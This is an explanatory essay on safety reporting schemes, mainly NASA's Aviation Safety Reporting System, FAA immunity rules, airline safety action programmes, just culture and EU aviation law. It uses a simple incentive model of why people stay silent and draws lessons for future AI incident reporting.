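# Safety reporting and bug bounties: what has worked in aviation and software security, and what could work for AI

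## What do hazard-reporting schemes do, and why do people stay silent?

Hazard reporting means collecting warnings from people who have seen a danger and passing them to people who can act on them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an American nuclear plant then running at 9 percent power. The operators interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they trusted a gauge that showed the water level rising. No serious harm followed. The reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator both investigated, and one of the manufacturer's engineers wrote a warning in an internal memorandum. But the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident later found that nobody had told other plants what their operators should do in such a case. On 28 March 1979 a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Report of Commission on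 the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Kemeny, 1979) describes the accident that followed as the worst in commercial nuclear power up to then.

In that case somebody did speak up, but the warning never left the company. A reporting scheme therefore has to get people to share their warnings and then pass those warnings to someone who can act on them. Many warnings never even make it into a memorandum, and the reasons have a lot to do with who suffers the consequences of speaking up.

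### Hazards, near misses and incidents

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit. At the two nuclear plants, the hazard was that a valve could stick open and operators had no proper guidance for when it did. Davis-Besse had a near miss, and Three Mile Island had an incident.

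Each law or reporting scheme sets its own threshold for what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries where failures can kill or injure people. They also count near misses as incidents, and they found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported events did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. But a near miss has no victim to complain, so it usually comes to light only if somebody who was there mentions it. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that existing lists of AI incidents rely on media reports, which arrive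 after the harm, and that developers have to be given a reason to share their near misses.

Hazards are even harder to find than incidents, since no event draws attention to them. Somebody has to look for them, for example by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to see how it fails. So the person able to report a hazard is often a specialist, while a user or bystander may be the first to notice an incident.

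Schemes also differ in who learns the reporter's name. In an open report, every recipient can see who sent it. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the name but keeps it secret. In an anonymous report, only the sender knows it. Anonymity makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible, and a first account of a confusing event usually needs some. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that people worry about being identified even in anonymous systems, perhaps because the details of an event can point to the few people who were present.

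### Four ways to get a hazard reported

A government, industry or company that wants to learn about hazards can protect or pay people who report them, require organisations to report them, or try to detect hazardous events without a report.

Schemes protect people who report hazards by keeping their names secret, promising to waive some penalties, or both. Who receives the report also matters a lot. A pilot has good reason to hesitate before confessing an error to the agency that can suspend their licence, so the US aviation reporting system sends reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Protection costs little money, but the authorities have to give up some punishments they could otherwise have imposed.

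Payment suits people who have no obligation to the organisation. Software companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in line with published rules. The American securities and derivatives regulators also pay insiders, giving whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions that result from their information.

A legal duty to report moves the burden from the individual to the organisation. Such duties can produce many reports. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers acting under legal requirements send about 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database on drugs and medical devices. But these duties mostly cover severe harm, so they leave out most near misses. Gaps in their wording can also let companies avoid reporting. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies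 did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

Detection does not require cooperation from anyone who was there. Inspectors visit, machines keep logs, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that searches the web for news stories about AI incidents. The monitor misses incidents that were never in the news. Logs and inspections can find some of these, but only if someone decided in advance to record or inspect the relevant things.

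Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of reporting, learning from failures and holding somebody accountable for them. They note that few schemes serve both, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose accounts would teach the most, and they suggest building a separate system for each goal. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites the European Union's aviation rules as an example of a combined approach, pairing mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a different division, with mandatory reporting for companies that develop AI models and voluntary reporting for downstream users.

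### Why silence is often rational

A person who reports a hazard may lose only an hour to filling in a form, or may be reprimanded, fired or lastingly disliked by a manager. The benefit goes mostly to strangers, such as the next crew or the next patient, who will never learn that the report spared them an accident. People who weigh only their own interests will therefore often keep quiet, even when a report would do far more good than harm.

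Reporting can seriously harm the person who does it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57–67% of the cases (a range because some records are incomplete), and 43–57% damaged their careers by speaking up. Four received death threats. These are famous cases, mostly of serious wrongdoing. Routine reports of small hazards probably end much better, but the famous cases are the ones that an employee deciding whether to report has heard of.

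Firms have their own reasons to stay silent. The most obvious is the risk of a lawsuit, because a frank internal investigation produces documents that a claimant can later use to prove negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, reports that in cyber insurance, insurers and policyholders who want to limit their liability sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and findings that could have prevented the next incident stay secret. A regulator may also fine a firm that reports candidly, and rivals may learn from the report for free. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. AI developers have likewise been reluctant to share technical details of their models and training data, which outsiders often need to understand a failure.

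*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that reporting will work better for risks that reporters themselves want reported, or where the scheme adds a safe harbour (a promise not to act against people who report within stated rules). Companies have some interest in hearing about a flaw that threatens their whole industry, but a company that alone suffers an embarrassing failure has no such interest, so the scheme's terms have to give it a reason to report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes giving AI firms that disclose near misses protection from liability or "good faith" credit with regulators.

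### A simple model of the decision

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Suppose that somebody has made an error and is deciding whether to report it. Let

- d be the chance that others discover the event anyway,
- S the penalty if they discover it and the person has not reported it,
- s the penalty after a report,
- r any reward for reporting, and
- c the cost of making the report.

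Penalties here include informal ones, such as a stalled career.

Someone who stays silent can expect to lose dS, the full penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Someone who files a confidential report gains r and pays c. The report itself gives nothing away, so the reduced penalty s falls due only if others discover the event independently, at an expected cost of ds. Comparing the two, a confidential report pays when

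r + d(S − s) > c.

If the report itself exposes the reporter, the penalty s is certain, and reporting pays only when

r + dS − s > c.

For example, there might be no reward (r = 0), a full penalty of S = 100 and a reporting cost of c = 1. If the unit is a day's pay, reporting takes a day of paperwork and the full penalty is 100 days' pay.

| Type of report | Penalty after reporting (s) | Chance of discovery (d) | Benefit before cost | Cost (c) | Better choice |
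|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0 | 5% | 5 | 1 | Report |
| Confidential | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | Stay silent |
| Exposed | 20 | 5% | 5 − 20 = −15 | 1 | Stay silent |

Even with the penalty cut by 80%, an exposed reporter is worse off than someone who stays silent, because a certain loss of 20 is worse than a 5% chance of losing 100. An exposed report would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery exceeded 21% or the reduced penalty fell below 4. Confidentiality alone would also make reporting worthwhile. With the same reduced penalty of 20, a confidential report brings a benefit of 0.05 × 80 = 4, which exceeds the loss of 1 from making the report. The gap between the two kinds of report is always the expected penalty from cases that would otherwise have gone undiscovered, (1 − d)s, where d is the chance of discovery and s is the reduced penalty.

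Each of the four approaches changes a different part of the inequality. Protection lowers s or makes the report confidential. Payment raises r. A legal duty raises S, because failing to report becomes an offence, and better detection raises d. In the case where d is 0.5%, the person stays silent even though full forgiveness has brought s to zero. Getting them to report also takes a small reward, a shorter form, or a better chance of discovery. This is why leniency tends to need some detection to work. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* reaches a similar conclusion about companies, which have reason to look for and report a manager's crime when there is a definite threat of discovery and the leniency offered is reasonable.

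The inequality for exposed reports goes back to Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991), which left out the reward and the cost of reporting. In their model, a violator reports only if the penalty after reporting is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. They showed that an authority can set the reduced penalty at that level. The violator expects to lose the same amount as before, so breaking the rule is no more attractive, and the authority saves the expense of investigating people who have confessed. Forgiving everything would bring in reports but weaken deterrence. How much that matters depends on whether fear of punishment was preventing the errors, and such fear may do little to prevent honest mistakes.

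The incentives are different for someone who did nothing wrong. A stranger who finds a flaw in a company's software faces no penalty for keeping quiet, so S is zero. A promise of leniency can at best remove the fear of a lawsuit; it gives the stranger no positive reason to report the flaw. If self-interest were all that counted, the stranger would report only when r exceeded c, which is the basic case for paying outsiders.

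The model leaves out motives other than self-interest, and these matter a good deal. At least 87% of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted at least partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of the cases, though it was rarely on offer. Because people have a motive to describe themselves as principled, the researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. But they could not draw a sample of people who had stayed silent, and a sense of duty may well be weaker among them.

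The model also treats the decision as a single event, whereas firms deal with the same regulator for years. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had disclosed their own violations. Companies that disclosed and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. A report can therefore bring such a firm lighter scrutiny later, a benefit the inequality omits. Real reporters also don't know the values of d and s. They have to guess how likely discovery is and whether a promise of leniency will be kept, and a single broken promise could change that guess for everyone who hears of it.

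Finally, people may stay silent because they doubt that anything will come of a report. Beri and Baker recorded this doubt as a common deterrent, alongside fear of retaliation and social pressure. Even people who feel a duty to report have less reason to take the risk if they think nobody will read the warning. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to somebody inside the organisation, but by their last attempt more than 80% were going to somebody outside it.

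## How does a pilot's confidential report become a safety warning?

The main American system for collecting pilots' warnings is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA has run it since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it. The two agencies set it up after a crash in which a plane met a danger that another airline's crew had narrowly escaped six weeks earlier.

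### Two crews and one mountain

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to nearby Dulles because of strong crosswinds. A controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 while it was at 7,000 feet and still 44 miles out, but did not give a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude the side view of his chart gave for the start of the final approach. The overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for an earlier stretch. He noticed this figure on the way down but decided it did not apply to his route. The aircraft flew into Mount Weather in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

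The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that pilots and controllers understood the clearance differently. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew believed that a controller would not clear them for an approach until they were past all obstacles, while the controller believed that a crew in their position was responsible for its own height above the ground. About half an hour earlier, another crew had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude, and landed safely.

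In October a different crew had made the same premature descent, at night, and missed the mountain. The NTSB did not name the airline, but NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that argues for confidential reporting, identifies it as United. That January, United had started an internal scheme that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. After landing, the crew rechecked the chart, realised that they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, and reported it. United investigated, spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower, and warned all its crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. As at Davis-Besse, the warning stayed within the company.

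Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, said that United had told the FAA about its crews' confusion and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". According to the NTSB, United asked several of its pilots to read the chart, found that they all read it correctly, and saw no need to recommend any change to the FAA. But the NTSB also found that the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. So the FAA had heard of the ambiguity, but other airlines had not heard about the crew who misread the phrase and nearly died.

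Witnesses told the investigators that people kept such stories from the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. The FAA also had no formal system for reporting this kind of hazard.

### Why the FAA handed the job to NASA

In May 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme and offered to waive some penalties for people who used it. Connell says the programme received no reports in six months. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that someone else would have to receive the information. The objection fits the earlier model of the reporting decision, since a pilot who wrote to the FAA exposed himself completely and had only the FAA's word that the penalty would stay low.

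NASA could not fine anyone or suspend a licence. It also wanted the reports because researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were studying human error in aviation. William Reynard, a later director of ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that NASA would receive the reports and remove the names, and that the FAA promised not to ask for them. A federal rule later barred the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Connell thinks it mattered that the legal text named NASA as the recipient rather than just "a third party".

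ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of its first quarter, counts 1,464 reports. The contrast with the FAA's programme suggests that who received the reports mattered a great deal, but other things changed too. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, had insisted on strong immunity for people who filed reports, and representatives of the aviation industry and its unions helped to design the system and then promoted it to their members.

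### From the form to the database

A crew descending towards an unfamiliar airport found that their arrival chart listed an altitude as 2,000 feet when it should have been 3,000. They confirmed the error, reprogrammed the flight computer and reported the chart. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the system's current director (Hooey, 2021), includes the case among the system's successes. Several people handle a report like this one.

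Anyone with a concern about aviation safety may file a report. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Pilots in general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, sent 16%, and flight attendants sent 15%. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent about 3%.

The ASRS reporting form, reproduced in Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), takes about half an hour to fill in. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers. Below it are boxes for the reporter's job and flying hours, the weather, the airspace, the type of aircraft and its altitude, and, if two aircraft came close, the distance between them. The largest part is a blank space for describing what happened. Many reporters never see this form, because they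 fill in their own airline's version and the airline sends the data on. In its 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with 107,100 forwarded by airlines and only 240 arriving on paper.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The senior analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look first for dangers that somebody should hear about immediately, then decide how much further study the report deserves. The form carries an instruction not to use it for accidents or crimes, and people who do so anyway lose their protection. In the 1990s, Reynard writes, ASRS sent accident reports to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice with the names still attached, and told the reporters it had done so.

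An analyst who finds a report unclear can telephone the person who wrote it, until NASA removes the reporter's name. This is the main practical advantage of a confidential report over an anonymous one. Analysts also combine reports of the same event into a single record. If a pilot and a controller both report a misunderstood clearance, a reader can see what each thought the other meant.

The analysts then remove the reporter's identity. They stamp the identification strip with the date and return it to the reporter, who may need it later as proof of having filed. They delete the names of people and companies, make dates and times less exact, and often replace the airport's code with "ZZZ". They do this by hand because details that are harmless separately can together identify a crew. Finally, ASRS destroys the original, so it no longer has a name to disclose. It says it has never revealed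 a reporter's identity.

Reports that merit full study also receive codes from a standard vocabulary, so a researcher can find, say, every record about runway lighting. After a quality check, these records enter a public database. In 2018, only about 7% of reports reached the database. ASRS sorts the rest into broad categories.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports expected per year | about 126,000 | 2025 | NASA |
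| Reports since 1976 | over 2.3 million | April 2026 | NASA |
| Alert messages since 1976 | over 8,150 | April 2026 | NASA |
| Share of reports in the public database | about 7% | 2018 | AOPA |
| Staff, full-time and part-time | 28 | 2018 | AOPA |
| Cost of the processing contract | about $3 million a year | 2025 | NASA |

At these figures, the contract costs about $24 per report, which is very little for half an hour of a professional's testimony and two expert readings. The low budget probably helps explain why so few reports are fully analyzed. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997. When she wrote *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* in the early 2000s, ASRS was receiving about 38,000 reports a year, less than a third of what it expects now.

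### From the database to a repair

When a report describes a continuing danger, ASRS writes to whoever can remove it, such as an airport, an FAA office, a manufacturer or a chart publisher. Urgent matters go out as Alert Bulletins and others as For Your Information notices. ASRS also discusses the more important ones with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In the case of the wrong altitude, the chart's publisher replied that it had missed that figure when it revised the chart. It had already issued a correction notice, and it promised new charts within two weeks.

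Some repairs take more judgement. Pilots reported that the LED lights in one runway were so bright they spoiled their night vision just before touchdown. The airport tried several settings with air traffic control, asked pilots for their opinion after landing, and made a dimmer setting the default. Some alerts require no physical repair. When ASRS passed on a complaint about ramp procedures at Charlotte in 2023, the airport found that a ramp controller had given the crew wrong instructions, and it worked with its controllers on giving correct ones.

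In another case, mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert reflected blinding light into passing cockpits. The FAA had approved the plant. Pilots complained to ASRS, which issued an alert, and the complaints also reached the California Energy Commission. The plant eventually changed where it pointed mirrors whose heat it did not need, and the complaints subsided.

NASA could not have ordered any of these changes. It states that ASRS has no direct authority to correct safety problems and depends on the cooperation of others. According to Connell, ASRS does not even monitor whether the recipient of an alert acts on it. She defends this as necessary for neutrality, since people may stop reporting if they come to see ASRS as taking sides. Charles Billings, one of ASRS's founders, also thought that the people who run the aviation system should be the ones to weigh the benefits and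 drawbacks of each repair.

A warning can reach the right people without them acting on it. In its first quarter of operation, ASRS sent 130 alert bulletins and received responses about 108 of them, but a response may be just a polite refusal. The successes described above are also ones that NASA chose to publicise, so they don't show how often an alert leads to a repair.

Alerts have become much rarer in proportion to reports, falling from one for every 11 in that first quarter to one for every 246 in February 2026. Perhaps pilots began by reporting the hazards they had been complaining about for years. The growth in forwarded airline reports, many of which may describe one-off mistakes, could also explain some of the change.

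A pilot's momentary slip usually leaves nothing for an airport or a manufacturer to repair, but other pilots can still learn from it. Since 1979 ASRS has published extracts from reports of such slips in CALLBACK, a free monthly newsletter that is now read over 1.5 million times a year. Researchers and government agencies can also search the public database or ask ASRS to analyse the reports on a topic. NASA says this work contributed to much larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential talk and activity at critical stages of a flight.

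It is hard to say how much credit ASRS deserves. Connell says ASRS helped show why controllers should state an altitude when they clear a flight for an approach. But the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the TWA crash, lists that change among the FAA's responses to the accident investigation. Both could be true, since reports may have supported a change investigators had already proposed.

### Reporting inside one airline

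Britain's Confidential Human Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), an early foreign counterpart of ASRS, began in 1982. NASA lists it and more than a dozen other systems as applications of the ASRS model. An alternative that departs further from that model is for each airline to collect its own reports, as United did in 1974. Many American airlines now do this under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union.

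An airline's own reporting scheme can collect details that would mean little to outsiders, and the airline can change its training or procedures without having to persuade anyone else. But NASA also points out that the worries about lawsuits, embarrassment and competitors that keep firms silent can distort what people write, or lead managers to bury a finding. Above all, other airlines learn nothing unless the company passes the reports on.

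The current American system combines the two. ASRS expects about 85% of its reports to come through airlines, so its main role for most reporters is now to share more widely what their employer already knows. The other reporters often have nowhere else to report, either because they are private pilots with no airline safety department or because their employer is the problem.

### Why more reports need not mean more danger

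ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so there were fewer flights to report on, and the fall does not show that flying became safer.

Suppose that there are F flights in a year, that a certain kind of event happens on a share q of them, and that people report a share p of those events. Leaving duplicate reports aside, the number of reports is

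R = F × q × p.

A count of reports gives only R. Calculating the event rate, q, also requires the number of flights, F, and p. The number of flights is on record, but nobody knows p, because that would require counting the events that people did not report.

In this invented example, there are a million flights a year. At first an event happens on 2 flights in every 1,000 and people report 10% of the events, which makes 2,000 events and 200 reports a year. A few years later the event happens on only 1 flight in 1,000, but people have come to trust the system and report 30% of the events, which makes 1,000 events and 300 reports. The number of reports has risen by half even though the event is half as common.

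The value of p probably varies a lot. The FAA notes that some people have never heard of ASRS, that motives for reporting differ between groups in aviation, and that how serious an event seems affects whether anyone reports it. People who have broken a rule have an extra reason to file, because a prompt report can spare them a penalty. If one more large airline began to forward its reports, the total would jump even if the number of events stayed the same.

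The public database is a further selection of reports. Analysts choose most of its records for their safety interest, but in 2021 ASRS was fully processing every report about drones or hazardous materials for special studies for the FAA. Counting records would therefore overstate the share of all reports about those subjects.

Individual reports can also be wrong, and NASA does not verify them. For example, the FAA says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. For all these reasons, the FAA advises against using ASRS data to measure distributions or trends, and recommends using it to find hazards for further study by other means.

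A report doesn't have to be typical to be useful as a warning. One pilot can reveal a wrong altitude on a chart, because the publisher can check the chart. To find out how often a problem happens, the recipient of the alert has to look for other evidence. After a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with add-on winglets (upturned wingtips) had oscillated in light turbulence, the FAA searched for similar cases and found about 40. It then began a formal review of the risk.

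## What makes people in aviation willing to report their own mistakes?

A private pilot in California thought a controller had cleared them into the restricted airspace around a major airport. The controller had told them to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. The plane flew through a corner of the airspace, and nothing else happened. The pilot, who tells the story in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, reported the mistake to ASRS.

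NASA keeps the names of pilots who report mistakes secret, but this does little to protect a pilot whose mistake the FAA has already noticed, for example on radar. The FAA therefore also offers limited immunity, a promise to waive some penalties for people who report, under stated conditions.

### What the FAA forgives

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), circular 00-46F, sets out the current terms. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days. Pilots prove this with the stamped identification strip that NASA returns. The FAA reasons that filing shows a "constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations.

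The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or events that reveal a lack of qualification or competence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the five years before the event.

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports it to NASA within a week. The FAA finds a violation but imposes no suspension. If the pilot makes another honest mistake two years later, NASA will still protect the report, but the FAA can't waive the penalty again because of the earlier finding. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007) describes some who misunderstood the limit on waivers and thought they could file only one report in five years.

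The FAA used to offer more protection to people who reported their mistakes. On an early form, it promised no disciplinary action over a covered incident if the report arrived within five days. The FAA came to believe that this immunity stopped it from enforcing its rules properly, and in 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed withdrawing the immunity. The aviation community objected at once, and the FAA settled on waiving the penalty while keeping the power to rule that a violation had occurred.

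The FAA has become more lenient about the deadline for filing a report. Pilots often learned of a possible violation only when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, when the deadline had already passed. The FAA now counts the time from when the pilot knew or should have known of the problem, a change that AOPA traces to the previous edition of the circular. Many officials had already been doing this informally.

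A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports for enforcement. The waiver of penalties, however, is a policy in a circular that by its own terms is not legally binding, so pilots also have to trust the FAA to honor it.

It is unclear how many people file mainly for the waiver. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from its legal service, says pilots often do. The FAA has said that reports filed to reduce the reporter's blame are increasingly the exception, because more people have come to trust the system. Neither gives figures. A report filed out of self-interest can still reveal a problem such as a confusing chart, but the person filing it has a reason to make the mistake sound as innocent as possible.

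### When the employer and the regulator read the report

Many airline employees can also report through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), set up by an agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. A committee of one manager, one employee representative and one FAA inspector considers the reports.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a programme manager sends each report to a review committee, with or without the reporter's name. The committee decides whether any exclusion applies, investigates, interviews people if it needs to, and proposes a remedy. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a report qualifies for the programme, but the committee can still reject it.

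Decisions require consensus, which means that every member must find the result acceptable, even if they would prefer another. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report, so the union has a say but cannot veto the FAA's decision.

Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who sent it. This can apply even if the FAA had already opened an investigation. In return, the reporter may have to accept training, mentoring, counselling or another examination. The company should keep these measures out of personnel files. If the reporter does not complete them satisfactorily, the committee excludes the report and refers the event to the FAA.

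The committee also recommends changes to the company's procedures. If the company declines, the programme records its reason. A reporter who refuses a remedy, however, can lose protection.

The consequences of exclusion depend on what the person did. If the report involves suspected crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence and the company can use it for discipline. For other excluded conduct, such as recklessness, the FAA can use only basic knowledge of the event, including the time, place and apparent violation, to start an independent investigation, and it may not build its case from the reporter's account.

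ASAP has to forgive more than ASRS because its reports go to the employer and an FAA inspector helps decide the case. The earlier reporting inequality implies that someone exposed in this way may be better off staying silent if even a modest penalty remains, including retraining or embarrassment.

A pilot also has a strong reason to report an event if the other pilot in the cockpit intends to. The committee may learn from one pilot's report that the other committed a violation. It can then invite the other pilot to file as well, and it refers the violation to the FAA if they do not.

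Employers promise less protection than the regulator does. A company generally may not use an ASAP report to discipline someone, but it can act on evidence it obtained independently. Unless an agreement with the union says otherwise, employers keep full discretion except where the report is the only source of the information, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Pilots may therefore fear their managers more than the FAA.

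These fears can become part of a wider labour dispute, because any party can withdraw from an ASAP at any time and for any reason. In 2008 the pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed after the company and the union failed to agree on renewing it. They disagreed mainly about protection from company discipline. Programmes at Delta and its subsidiary Comair also stopped for a time. Pilots at these airlines therefore lost one of the safer ways to report hazards.

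### Where honest error ends

All these exclusions are based on the idea of a just culture, which draws a line between honest error and recklessness and punishes only recklessness. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, argued in *Human error* (2000) that people will report only if they share an understanding of where that line is. He wanted organisations to look beyond the person who made the error to the conditions in which people work.

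David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, turned the idea into practical advice for managers. He advised them to console someone who made a simple mistake, coach someone who had drifted into a risky habit without recognizing the danger, and punish only people who consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

The Californian pilot clearly made an honest mistake, misunderstanding a message that another transmission had partly blocked. By contrast, three Northwest Airlines pilots flew a Boeing 727 from Fargo to Minneapolis in March 1990 after a night of heavy drinking. They landed safely, but a federal jury convicted all three. Neither flight hurt anybody. The difference is that the Northwest crew chose to take a serious risk with their passengers' lives.

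People who break a rule because everyone around them does fall between these cases. For example, a mechanic might skip an inspection step that colleagues have skipped for years without trouble. Marx would probably coach the mechanic and ask why the habit spread. An ASAP committee would have to exclude the report if the mechanic knew that the rules required the step, because the FAA defines intentional conduct as knowingly doing something prohibited. The FAA makes a narrow exception for a captain who breaks a rule to meet an emergency in flight. This strictness is a drawback because a shortcut that a whole workshop takes is a bigger hazard than one person's slip.

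In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objects that the facts of an incident don't settle whether an act was reckless. Somebody has to decide, and they usually do so after learning how it ended, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time. Dekker thinks it matters most who has the authority to make that decision. A good definition of recklessness won't much reassure an employee who expects a hostile manager or a prosecutor to apply it.

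Dekker seems right about what worries reporters, but someone still has to draw a line and decide, for example, whether the Northwest crew should fly again. The ASAP committee partly addresses his concern by giving the reporter's colleagues a say in the judgement, though the FAA makes the final decision.

### A duty to report, with protection

Since November 2015, European law (Regulation 376/2014) has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff to report listed events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They have 72 hours from learning of the event, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authorities. People can report anything else they consider dangerous through a voluntary channel.

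The regulation combines this duty with protection. National authorities may not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, unless national criminal law applies. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and write its own just-culture rules, and employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks them.

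Denmark had tried a similar combination for its air traffic controllers in 2001. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the year after the reform, compared with 15 in the year before it. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This smaller increase is the better guide to how willingness to report changed, because it compares the same kind of event. The reform changed the duty to report and the protection together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

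### Reporting when a computer is watching

Better detection should also encourage people to report, provided that reporting reduces the penalty. The FAA had introduced software in its control centres that automatically flagged aircraft that flew closer together than allowed. In *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987), the organisational researcher Michal Tamuz found that pilots made more voluntary reports to ASRS once the software was in use.

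The inequality predicts this. Suppose the full penalty would do a pilot 100 units of harm, a finding of violation without a fine or suspension would do 20 through worry and lost reputation, and the effort of filing a report is equivalent to 1. Filing a confidential report is worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 1.25%. A pilot who thinks the chance is 1% stays silent, but files if new software raises it to 5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small change in the chance of detection can change the decision. The software records that two aircraft came too close but not why, which the pilot can explain.

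The finding is an imperfect test, since reports may have risen partly because there were more events. *NMAC Publicity Distorts Safety Picture* (Leyden, 1987) also describes how the FAA overhauled its handling of near-collision reports in 1985, after admitting that the old system had led to under-reporting. The FAA set strict deadlines and ordered quarterly audits. Publicity about near-collisions may also have prompted some pilots to report.

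Someone who broke a rule deliberately gains nothing by filing an ASRS report, however good detection is, because the penalty is the same with or without one. These violations have to be detected without the violator's help, and detection works badly when the people who run it have something to hide. Quality Digest reports that a government inspector general found intentional misclassification of controllers' errors at the Dallas-Fort Worth approach control facility. The FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager from their posts and sped up the installation of software there to detect when aircraft lose the required separation.

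The FAA also made reporting safer for controllers. In 2008 it introduced the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, under which it promises not to punish them for mistakes they report. The next year it removed their names from official error reports. The local facility would still know who was involved so that it could arrange training, according to AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009).

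Within a few years, more than 60% of controllers had filed at least one report through the new programme, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, and together they had filed over 48,000. Controllers' reports rose from about 1% of what ASRS received each year to about 10% in 2010 and 2011. Fewer controllers were writing to ASRS directly, so some had switched to the new programme, but that cannot explain a tenfold rise. The protection probably explains a good part of it, though stricter detection may have helped.

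Even a programme that receives many reports can disappoint the people who send them. In 2012 the inspector general said that the FAA was collecting a lot of data from the controllers' programme but not using it effectively to improve safety (Claims Journal, 2012). A union official disagreed, and the Flight Safety Foundation counted 150 cases in which the reports had led to corrections.

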